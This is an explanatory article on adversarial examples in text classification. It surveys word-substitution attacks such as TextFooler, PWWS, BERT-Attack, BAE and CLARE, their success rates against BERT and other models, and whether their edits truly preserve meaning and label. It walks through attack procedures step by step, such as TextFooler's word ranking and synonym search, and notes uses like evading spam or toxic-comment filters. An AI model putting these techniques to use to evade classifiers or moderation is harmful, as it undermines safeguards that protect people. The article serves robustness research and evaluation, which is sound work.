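# Meaning preservation and human validation of adversarial examples in text

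## What is an adversarial example in text, and how is one made?

An adversarial example is an input edited so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though, by some stated standard, the correct answer has not changed. In text, the model under attack, called the victim model, is usually a classifier, which sorts passages into a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or sport and business news. The attacker takes a passage that the classifier gets right, swaps a few words for supposed synonyms, and stops when the classifier's answer changes. The edits are together called the perturbation. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

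Researchers make adversarial examples to find out how easily someone could evade a spam filter or a toxic-comment detector, to study what a classifier's answers depend on, and to add hard cases to training data. All three uses require the edit to leave the correct answer unchanged. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that changes its answer to match has made no mistake.

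### From images to text

The idea comes from image recognition. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who added small computed changes to pictures and found that image classifiers often failed on them while people's judgements stayed the same. A picture is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can nudge all of them at once. A common rule caps the nudge:

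‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Here η is the perturbation, and the rule means that no pixel changes by more than ε, a number the attacker chooses. If ε is small enough, nobody can tell the two pictures apart, so nobody needs to check that the changed picture still shows a cat.

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to text. An attacker can represent words as vectors and change those slightly, but the new vector generally doesn't correspond to any word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) states that in language "all changes are perceptible", and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about any two different sequences of text. Small edits can also change the meaning substantially, as when deleting a "not" reverses a verdict. *Word-level Textual Adversarial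 Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who changes "she" to "he" in the input to a model that identifies gender. The model's answer changes, but the attack is invalid because the right answer changes too.

So "imperceptible" had to give way to some claim about meaning, though the word itself lingered. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, still write down a bound on the size of the perturbation, as in image work, and then explain what it amounts to in text: no misspellings, correct grammar and no significant shift in meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask that people classify the edited text as before, that it mean the same as the original, and that it read naturally. Their formal definition is thinner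 than that:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X), and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

F is the victim model, X the original text, X_adv the edited text, and Sim a function that scores how similar two texts are. The formula uses ε, as the image work does, but here ε limits a computed score. Only an experiment can show whether readers find the same meaning in two texts that score high. Researchers also disagree about which of the requirements an adversarial example has to meet.

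### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack is a software library in which Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from interchangeable pieces. They divided each attack into four parts, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) later adopted the same division.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong class. With only two classes, there is no difference. The transformation generates possible edits. In a word-substitution attack, these are candidate replacements for each word, which may come from a thesaurus, neighbouring word vectors or a language model's predictions. The constraints are automatic tests that an edited text must pass, such as a minimum similarity score, a matching part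 of speech, no new grammatical errors or a cap on the share of words changed.

Finally, the search method determines the order in which the attack tries edits. It cannot try every combination, because a twenty-word review with ten candidate replacements for each word has 11²⁰ possible versions, about 7 × 10²⁰, and each trial requires a query to the victim model. Most attacks therefore search greedily, one word at a time, and some evolve a population of edited texts.

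Separating the search from the constraints helps readers interpret results, because a better search and a looser constraint can each raise an attack's success rate, and the rate alone does not show which one did.

An attack also comes with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Most of the word-substitution attacks described below assume a black-box setting, where the attacker can submit texts and see the predicted class and its confidence score, but knows nothing about the model's parameters or training data.

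### TextFooler, step by step

The attack that Jin and colleagues built, TextFooler, became the usual baseline. It works as follows.

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and query the victim model again. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the score of the correct class Y: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone flips the answer, the attack adds the rise in the score of the new class. It then ranks the words and leaves out stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing those tends to wreck the grammar.
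2. Take the most important word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, word vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. Keep neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors; it equals 1 when they point the same way.)
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
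4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and compare the sentence before and after. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, supplies the vectors, and the attack drops any candidate whose sentence scores below a set threshold.
5. Query the victim model with the survivors. If any of them flips the answer, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. If none does, make the substitution that lowers the correct class's score the most, then go back to step 2 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

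The ranking in step 1 accounts for much of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words, changing the same share of the text, the attacked model's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3%; with the ranking, it fell to 11.5%. Step 5 matters because even a filter that is right most of the time gets many chances to be wrong. The attack makes 166 queries on average for one of these reviews and needs only one combination that both flips the model's answer and passes the filters.

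An edit can preserve a text's label without fully preserving its meaning or naturalness. TextFooler was given this negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. Any reader would still take the sentence for a complaint, so the correct label is still negative. But the meaning has shifted slightly, because "contrived" is an insult in a review and "engineered" is not quite one. The new wording is also less natural, since it is hard to imagine a reviewer writing "impossibly engineered circumstances".

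### How researchers count success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an edit that changes the answer and passes the attack's own constraints. After-attack accuracy is the victim model's accuracy once every successful edit has replaced its original. Attackers normally leave alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong, which ties the two measures together:

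after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The figures that drew attention were for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapted to particular tasks by further training. The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler against BERT and introduces the datasets that most later studies use.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
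|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | One-sentence film reviews, positive or negative | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | Customer reviews, positive or negative | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG's News | News items in four topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake News | News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
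| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI | The same task, with more varied sources | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

Older kinds of network did even worse. On IMDB, the accuracy of an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time, dropped from 89.8% to 0.3% after changes to about one word in twenty, and the accuracy of a convolutional network dropped from 89.2% to zero.

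On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead calculates the success rate over the whole test set, including inputs that the model got wrong before any attack, which would make this result 74.5%.

Neither measure involves human judgment. If nearly all of TextFooler's edits preserve the label, BERT's classification of sentiment depended alarmingly on exact wording. But if a large share of them changed the label or produced nonsense, the same percentages partly count cases in which the model was right or no right answer existed. The validity of the examples came to matter so much because the percentages are identical in both cases.

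### Other attacks that recur

Six more attacks come up again and again in the studies of validity. They differ mainly in where their candidate words come from.

- The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 edited copies of a text, combines the most promising ones and edits the offspring again. Its candidates are neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings that also fit the context according to a language model. It succeeded on 97% of inputs against an LSTM on IMDB and on 70% against an SNLI model.
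- PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database, and swaps names for other names of the same type. It orders the replacements by each word's influence on the answer together with the damage its best substitute does. An LSTM on IMDB fell from 84.9% to 2.0%; on AG's News a convolutional network fell only from 90.6% to 56.7%.
- SememePSO, by Zang and colleagues, treats words as interchangeable when HowNet, a hand-annotated lexicon, gives them the same sememes, or minimal units of meaning. Its search moves a "swarm" of edited texts towards the best ones found so far. Against BERT on IMDB it succeeded 98.7% of the time.
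- BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) present in *BERT-ATTACK*, uses an ordinary BERT to propose replacements against a BERT that has had further training as a classifier. On IMDB it brought accuracy down to 11.4% with 4.4% of the words changed.
- BAE hides a word and has BERT fill the gap, or inserts a new word beside an existing one. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, tested it on LSTMs, convolutional networks and BERT.
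- CLARE can replace a word, insert one or merge two into one, with the help of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, report 79.1% success against BERT on AG's News.

TextFooler's success rate was 56.1% in that last comparison, but 86.7% on the same dataset in the original experiments. Success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable, even for the same attack on the same type of model.

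BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all get candidate words from masked language models, which learn to predict hidden words from their context. A thesaurus lists words with similar meanings, but a masked language model proposes words that fit the context, and these can change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who introduced BAE, note that for "the food was good", BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad", which fits both the grammar and the context. They filter the suggestions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, so preserving the meaning depends largely on whether that encoder can distinguish the two sentences.

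The victim models in most of this literature date from 2018 to 2021. TextFooler's BERT had 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the success rates above describe models of that kind. Similar methods are still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again evolves populations of edited texts. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still attacks BERT and LSTMs, and adds Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. *PivotAttack* (2026) includes Qwen and Gemma among its victims and leaves out the inputs that these models refuse to answer, a problem that did not arise with plain classifiers. It measures quality by the share of words changed and an automatic similarity score, much as TextFooler did in 2019. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) edits single characters instead, on the ground that meaning is too hard to preserve when whole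 words change.

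## What makes a text adversarial example valid?

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model answer wrongly. Researchers differ on what to compare an answer with when deciding whether it is wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in use by this choice in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. As before, let F be the victim model, X the original text and X_adv the edited text. Let c(X) be the correct label of X.

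- Prediction change: F(X_adv) ≠ F(X). The model's answer differs from the one it gave before the edit.
- Corrupted instance: F(X_adv) ≠ c(X). The answer differs from the correct label of the original.
- Error region: F(X_adv) ≠ c(X_adv). The answer differs from the correct label of the edited text.

Only the error-region definition guarantees that the model has made a mistake. The other two match it if the model classified the original correctly and the edit didn't change the correct label. Attackers meet the first condition by choosing inputs that the model gets right, but swapping words can change the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues accept the assumption that the label stays the same for pairs of images that look the same to people, but they reject it as a general rule and recommend the error-region definition as the default. Even in a toy problem, where the correct rule is that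 certain bits of a string must all equal 1, they got different figures for how much an attacker has to change an input depending on the definition.

The error-region definition is hard to apply, though. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), researchers usually can't measure it because they have no labels for the edited inputs. People could label the finished examples, but having them read every version an attack tries would be impractical. Attacks therefore look for a changed prediction and use something computable as evidence that the label is still the same.

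### Similarity thresholds

The usual evidence of validity is a similarity score of at least ε, as in Jin and colleagues' formula. Five years later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, also required a minimum score, but used a language model to assign it on a scale from 1 to 5.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, divide the requirement in two. Rules about permitted edits, such as a ban on replacing stop words, first define a set of acceptable texts. A limit on distance then applies within that set:

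d(X, X_adv) = 1 − h · h_adv ≤ ε

Here h and h_adv are the sentence vectors of the two texts, scaled to length 1, so d is one minus their cosine similarity. Raina and Gales call ε the imperceptibility threshold. They measure how easy a text is to attack by the smallest d at which an acceptable edit changes the model's answer. Which texts were easiest to attack varied between attacks, and Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' inconsistent definitions of imperceptibility.

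A threshold has the advantage that two laboratories using the same encoder and the same ε will always agree about which edited texts qualify. But they are agreeing about a similarity score, and lowering the minimum from 0.8 to 0.7 would make some texts count as adversarial examples without any change in how readers understand them.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues proposed a definition that does not depend on any particular score. An attack succeeds if it satisfies its goal function and the edited text passes every constraint C₁(X, X_adv), …, Cₙ(X, X_adv). Each constraint is one of four kinds of yes-or-no test, and either people or software can carry it out.

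| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

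A text can easily have some of these properties and lack others. "A winter's day" is good English, differs from the original by four letters and would not make most people suspect a change, but its meaning is different. A patient reader can still recover the meaning of the garbled version. "Gonna" preserves the meaning, but the word was first recorded in 1806, so anyone who knows the period will suspect an edit. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes unnoticed in a kindergartner's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

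Morris and colleagues do not require every attack to have all four properties. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, for example, while attacks that misspell words give it up deliberately, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences set no limit on overlap. Researchers also dispute how many of these properties a real attacker needs. Word-substitution attacks face the strictest standard because their designers aim for all four.

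The classification does not set a limit on how much the meaning may change. Morris and colleagues propose setting one by asking people to rate whether the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4. This threshold is a convention, like the perturbation bound ε, but it applies to readers' judgements.

### Attacks on translation

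A translation system outputs a sentence, so a successful attack can't be defined as one that changes the predicted class. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) propose in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. They point out that without the condition on the source, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial". A system that translated the perturbed sentence perfectly would then appear to fail, because its output would not match the reference translation of the original.

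Their measure has two parts. The source similarity, s_src, compares the original and edited source sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The target decrease, d_tgt, is the proportion by which the translation's similarity to the reference falls:

d_tgt = (s_before − s_after) / s_before, or 0 if the similarity does not fall

An attack succeeds if s_src + d_tgt > 1, or equivalently d_tgt > 1 − s_src, which means the translation must lose more meaning than the source did.

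Michel and colleagues tried several ways of choosing replacement words. Against one French-to-English system, unrestricted replacement damaged the translations most, with an average d_tgt of 0.26, but it also reduced the similarity of the source sentences to 0.74, so the sum was just under 1. Restricting replacements to the ten nearest neighbours among the system's own word vectors gave 0.78 + 0.15 = 0.93. In one example, this changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "interrogez faire cela ?", replacing "why" with "interrogate". Only swapping letters within words clearly passed, at 0.87 + 0.24, or about 1.10 before rounding.

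These figures use chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. It tracked human judgements better than the more common scores BLEU and METEOR, but it tends to give a higher score to a misspelling like "Puorquoi" than to a perfect synonym with a different spelling.

Unlike the four constraints, the sum also allows an edit to lose some of the source's meaning, as long as the translation loses more. This works for translation, where an output can be partly wrong. In classification, a changed answer counts as a total loss, so d_tgt is 1 and an edit with almost no similarity to the original would still pass. Michel and colleagues therefore say that the threshold needs adapting for classifiers.

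### Meaning preservation and label preservation

In classification, attackers preserve meaning mainly to preserve the label, but preserving one does not always preserve the other. The natural language processing (NLP) survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) explicitly separates the two. Meaning preservation is a relation between two texts, whereas label preservation is a relation between their correct labels, which depend on the task.

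An edit can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can move the passage into the other class. This edit would pass a perfect test of meaning, yet a classifier that changed its answer would be right.

Substitutions change a text's meaning without changing its correct label far more often than the reverse. If a review says that "the kid steals every scene" and an attacker replaces "kid" with "girl", the review gains a detail but is still positive. The same substitution can change the correct label in textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which follows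 from it. If the hypothesis becomes "a girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

Even replacing a word with its antonym may not change the label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which entails "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the sentence odd, but the entailment still holds because it depends on the second half of the sentence.

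For sentiment, then, requiring an edited review to keep its meaning is usually stricter than requiring it to keep its label, and the same set of edits can look poor by the first standard and acceptable by the second. Keeping the label is enough for testing whether the classifier made an error, but the meaning must also be preserved if the edits are described as synonym substitutions, or if an essay is supposed to keep its argument while evading a detector.

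A third possibility is that the edited text has no correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) allows for this with images. It assumes an ideal labeller that can assign any input either a class or a "garbage class", and it requires models to agree with the labeller only on inputs that have a class. Text needs the same provision because substitutions can reduce a review to nonsense. Neither "positive" nor "negative" is then correct, and a changed answer is little evidence of how well the classifier recognises sentiment.

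Researchers can also correct the label instead of keeping it fixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), the researchers checked texts they had altered by deletion, negation or synonym replacement. They discarded meaningless texts and changed the label where the meaning required it, until they had 200 samples for each dataset. This makes the error-region definition measurable but requires a person to read every text.

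### When the model is right to change its answer

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a review that ranks a film among an actor's "best screen work". An attacker might change "best" to "top", which leaves the review positive, or to "worst", which makes it negative. The classifier may label either version positive or negative, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Edit | Correct label now | Model's answer | Model wrong? | Label preserved? | Successful attack? |
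|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | Positive | Positive | No | Yes | No |
| "top" | Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "worst" | Negative | Positive | Yes | No | No |
| "worst" | Negative | Negative | No | No | No |

An attack program checks only the model's output, so it stops and records a success when the prediction changes from "positive" to "negative". This can happen because the program substituted "top" and the model misclassified the text, or because it substituted "worst" and the model correctly classified the new text as negative. Unless a constraint blocks "worst", the program counts both as successes. Human raters have found many cases of the second kind among the reported successes of published attacks.

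Zhou and colleagues' formula has this ambiguity. They call its first condition "misclassification" but write it as F(X_adv) ≠ F(X), which only requires the prediction to change. Their truth table follows the error-region definition because it compares the model's answer with the new correct label. The formula and the table agree only if the consistency score detects every edit like "worst".

If a text contains the word "worst" and the model still classifies it as "positive", the model has made a mistake. An attack that counts only changed predictions as successes will miss it.

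### The opposite failure

Tramèr and colleagues call inputs of this sort invariance adversarial examples. The edit is small, the correct label changes to another class, and the model's answer stays where it was:

F(X_adv) = F(X), c(X_adv) ≠ c(X), and d(X, X_adv) ≤ ε

Training a model to ignore small edits can produce this failure, which they call excessive invariance. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then edited images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. Although the guarantee held, the classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images edited by a program and 12% of those edited by hand.

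No single distance limit ε works if an edit that changes the correct label can be smaller than one that preserves it. A small ε leaves harmless edits uncovered, and a large one trains the model to ignore changes that matter. The problem is acute in text because changing one word can change the correct label, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always agrees with the true labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose that every text with the same label as a text X were closer to X than any text with a different label. Anyone with one labelled example of each class could then classify X without error by giving it the label of the nearest example. An imperfect distance measure can still be useful, since a system that handles the task better than the victim model can catch many bad edits.

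Chen and colleagues found excessive invariance in text as well. They tested BERT on two questions, one about "the difference between analog and digital system" and the other about the main difference between them. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one question, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT on the entailment dataset MultiNLI while randomly swapping words for close neighbours, to teach it to ignore such swaps. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 37% to 11%, but that of an attack that inserted one antonym rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 67%. Another training method, A2T, cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT to 22% and left the antonym attack's almost unchanged, so the side effect is avoidable. Chen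 and colleagues' own method trains the model to place a text near its synonym version and far from its antonym version. With it, the antonym attack's success rate against BERT fell to about 35%, and the synonym attack's was about 26%.

The antonym figures also have a validity problem, because Chen and colleagues generated the edits automatically and assumed that each one changed the label. Their own weather example shows that an edit may not change it, so the model was probably right to keep its answer in some of the counted failures.

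Contrast sets avoid this by having experts write the edits. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to test items from ten datasets, typically changing the correct label, and recorded the new label. They describe adversarial examples as almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. One negative film review became positive after a few edits, such as changing "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious". BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read.

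TextFooler caused a far larger drop on IMDB, but it searches for edits that fool the specific model being tested, whereas Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without consulting a model. Most of their edits took one to three minutes each. They acknowledge that passing such a test doesn't prove that a model understands the task, because no expert can write every possible edit.

Wang and colleagues regard tests that keep the label and tests that change it as complementary. Both are useful because a classifier that called every review positive would have an attack success rate of zero on tests that keep the label, but would fail tests that change it from positive to negative.

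### Did researchers borrow the wrong idea?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that much of NLP research has adopted a standard of robustness from image recognition that fits language badly. Under that standard, a model is robust at an input if its answer stays the same everywhere within a small distance of that input. The NLP version replaces nearby pixel values with nearby word vectors or lists of permitted substitutes, which covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. Swapping words one for one leaves the order and structure of a sentence unchanged, while people restate things by reordering clauses, splitting sentences or denying the opposite.

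They instead propose semantic robustness, which is a model's ability to handle a linguistic phenomenon, such as negation, across the sentences in which it occurs. They used test sentences generated from templates to compare ordinary models with models trained to be robust in the older sense. The older kind of robustness did not carry over to complex phenomena, but training for semantic robustness could improve performance on them.

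The criticism that word-substitution tests are too narrow is hard to dispute, and Chen and colleagues' antonym results support it. But the tests still have value. Substitution is a special case of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own notion of robustness, and a classifier that changes its prediction when "totally" is replaced with "fully" has a defect whether or not it can handle negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiments also leave room for doubt, since they used templates and mostly small models, and BERT did much better than the others.

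Other researchers have tried to repair the borrowed notion. *NLP Verification* (2024) still uses bounded regions of vector space, within which a program can prove that a model's answer never changes, but it also measures the "embedding gap" between these regions and actual sentences. It tests how well a verified region generalises by generating character-, word- and sentence-level variations of real sentences. This answers part of the objection, because a proof about a region that contains hardly any real sentences is of little use. The method still depends on the variations keeping the meaning of the original sentences.

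*CDAE* (2026) still trains on that assumption. It aims to keep a language model's sentence representations stable under meaning-preserving changes, and it emphasizes naturally occurring changes over attacks.

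## Do word-similarity rules select real synonyms?

A word-substitution attack starts from a candidate set, the list of words it will try in place of an original word. Some attacks also require a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one. The fewer of these candidates that are synonyms, the more the attack depends on later checks of the whole sentence to preserve meaning.

### Where the replacement words come from

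PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, which groups synonyms into sets, one for each sense of a word. People compiled these sets by hand, so they looked like a safe source, and PWWS applies no similarity threshold to its candidates.

The genetic attack and TextFooler use word vectors. Ordinary vectors, such as the widely used GloVe set, are based on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But antonyms do too, since people write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in much the same way. Among the GloVe vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that chose from this list could easily turn a complaint into a compliment. Both attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which keep antonyms apart. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated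 Adversarial Text* describes a 2026 attack whose genetic search still relies on GloVe for similarity of meaning.

Masked language models were meant to suggest substitutes that fit the context. A thesaurus or a list of neighbouring vectors gives the same candidates for a word wherever it occurs, while BERT's predictions depend on the rest of the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "The restaurant service was poor". A fixed list may replace "poor" with "broke", which suits a poor person but not poor service, whereas a method that uses the context could choose "terrible".

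BAE hides the word to be replaced, but BERT-Attack leaves it in place and takes the words to which BERT assigns the highest probability at that position. Li and colleagues preferred this because "I like the" followed by a gap gives a model no basis for choosing "cat" over "dog". They expected the visible word to make the predictions closer to it in meaning. In sentiment tasks, they also used a separate dictionary to remove antonyms.

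### How counter-fitting works

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) worked on dialogue systems, where confusing requests for cheap and expensive restaurants is a serious error. Their method, described in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, starts with an existing vector for each word and adjusts these vectors to minimize the sum of three penalties. Let v be a word's original vector and v′ its adjusted one. The distance between two vectors is d = 1 − cosine similarity, and τ(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

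The first penalty pushes antonyms apart. It adds up, over every listed pair of antonyms u and w,

τ(δ − d(v′_u, v′_w)), with δ = 1

A pair of antonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a distance of 0.2 and adds 0.8 to the total. The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles, where their cosine similarity is 0.

The second pulls synonyms together. For every listed pair of synonyms, it adds

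τ(d(v′_u, v′_w) − γ), with γ = 0

This penalty disappears only when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

The third preserves the original space, because the original vectors contain information from very large amounts of text that no list of word pairs can supply. For each word i and each original neighbour j within a distance of 0.2, it adds

τ(d(v′_i, v′_j) − d(v_i, v_j))

This term adds a penalty when neighbours move further apart than they were, but not when they move closer. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three penalties equal weight, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

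The lists contained 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. That is less than one listed synonym per word on average, so most of a word's 50 nearest neighbours were not listed as its synonyms. They are close because their original vectors were close, or because the adjustment moved them there indirectly. After counter-fitting, the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "British" were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain". The antonym-like "American" is no longer among them, but replacing "British" with "BBC" in "a British film" would still change the meaning.

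Jin and colleagues chose these vectors for TextFooler because of their results on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe. For Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases, it raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.74, close to the individual annotators' average of 0.78. These results were a good reason to prefer counter-fitted vectors to ordinary ones, but they only measure how well the vectors put given pairs in roughly the right order. They don't show whether the words nearest to "British" can replace it in a particular sentence, which is what an attack requires.

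### The thresholds in use

An attack that takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours will get 50 words even if the word has only two synonyms. The minimum similarity is meant to remove the rest. Two attacks in the table, A2T and TFAdjusted, have stricter rules than TextFooler. A2T produces examples for the training method of the same name, and TFAdjusted is a version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues.

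| Attack | Candidates for each word | Minimum cosine similarity of the two words |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | All WordNet synonyms | None |
| Genetic attack | 8 nearest vectors | 0.75 |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest vectors | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code |
| A2T | 20 nearest vectors or 20 BERT predictions | 0.8 |
| TFAdjusted | 50 nearest vectors | 0.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 BERT predictions | None |
| BAE | 50 BERT predictions | None |
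| CLARE | All predictions above 0.5% probability, 42 on average | None |

The genetic attack actually limits the squared distance between the vectors to 0.5. Morris and colleagues point out that the two kinds of limit are equivalent when all vectors have length 1:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Setting the left side to 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.75.

Sources disagree on TextFooler's similarity threshold. Jin and colleagues report setting it to 0.7, which they found to balance the variety of candidates against their similarity. According to a comment in its source code, TextAttack uses 0.5 because TextFooler's released code and some test results pointed to that value. Later studies also report 0.5, but most used TextAttack or examples made by it, so they do not independently confirm the figure. The difference is considerable, since a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees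 between two vectors, while 0.5 allows up to 60. Counter-fitting aims for a cosine of 1 between synonyms and 0 between antonyms, so a threshold of 0.5 is halfway between the two targets.

A low minimum similarity also matters more because attacks do not choose candidates at random. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, observe that attacks tend to select words of low similarity, since the closest synonym is seldom the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The replacements also tend to be rare. In TextFooler's attacks on AG's News, the median original word occurred 736 times in the training data and the median replacement 18 times.

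### What the candidate sets contain

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines these lists in the most detail. It begins with WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense because a word usually has several. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym set for that sense is {recommend, commend}. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word means to push for something, and the set is {recommend, urge, advocate}. PWWS merges the sets, so it tries "commend", "urge" and "advocate" whichever sense is meant. In the review, "I highly commend it" is still favourable, but "I highly urge it" is unnatural English.

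To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements from 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier trained on AG's News. They used a program to determine the sense in which each original word was used. They then sorted the replacements by whether WordNet listed them as synonyms for that sense, as synonyms for a different sense, or, failing both, as other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend".

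Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. (An appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same 26,600 replacements.) In one news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood became one who had analysed "his lineage". In another, a company that "wins grant to study peptides" became one that "profits yield to bailiwick peptides", which makes no sense even though each replacement is in WordNet.

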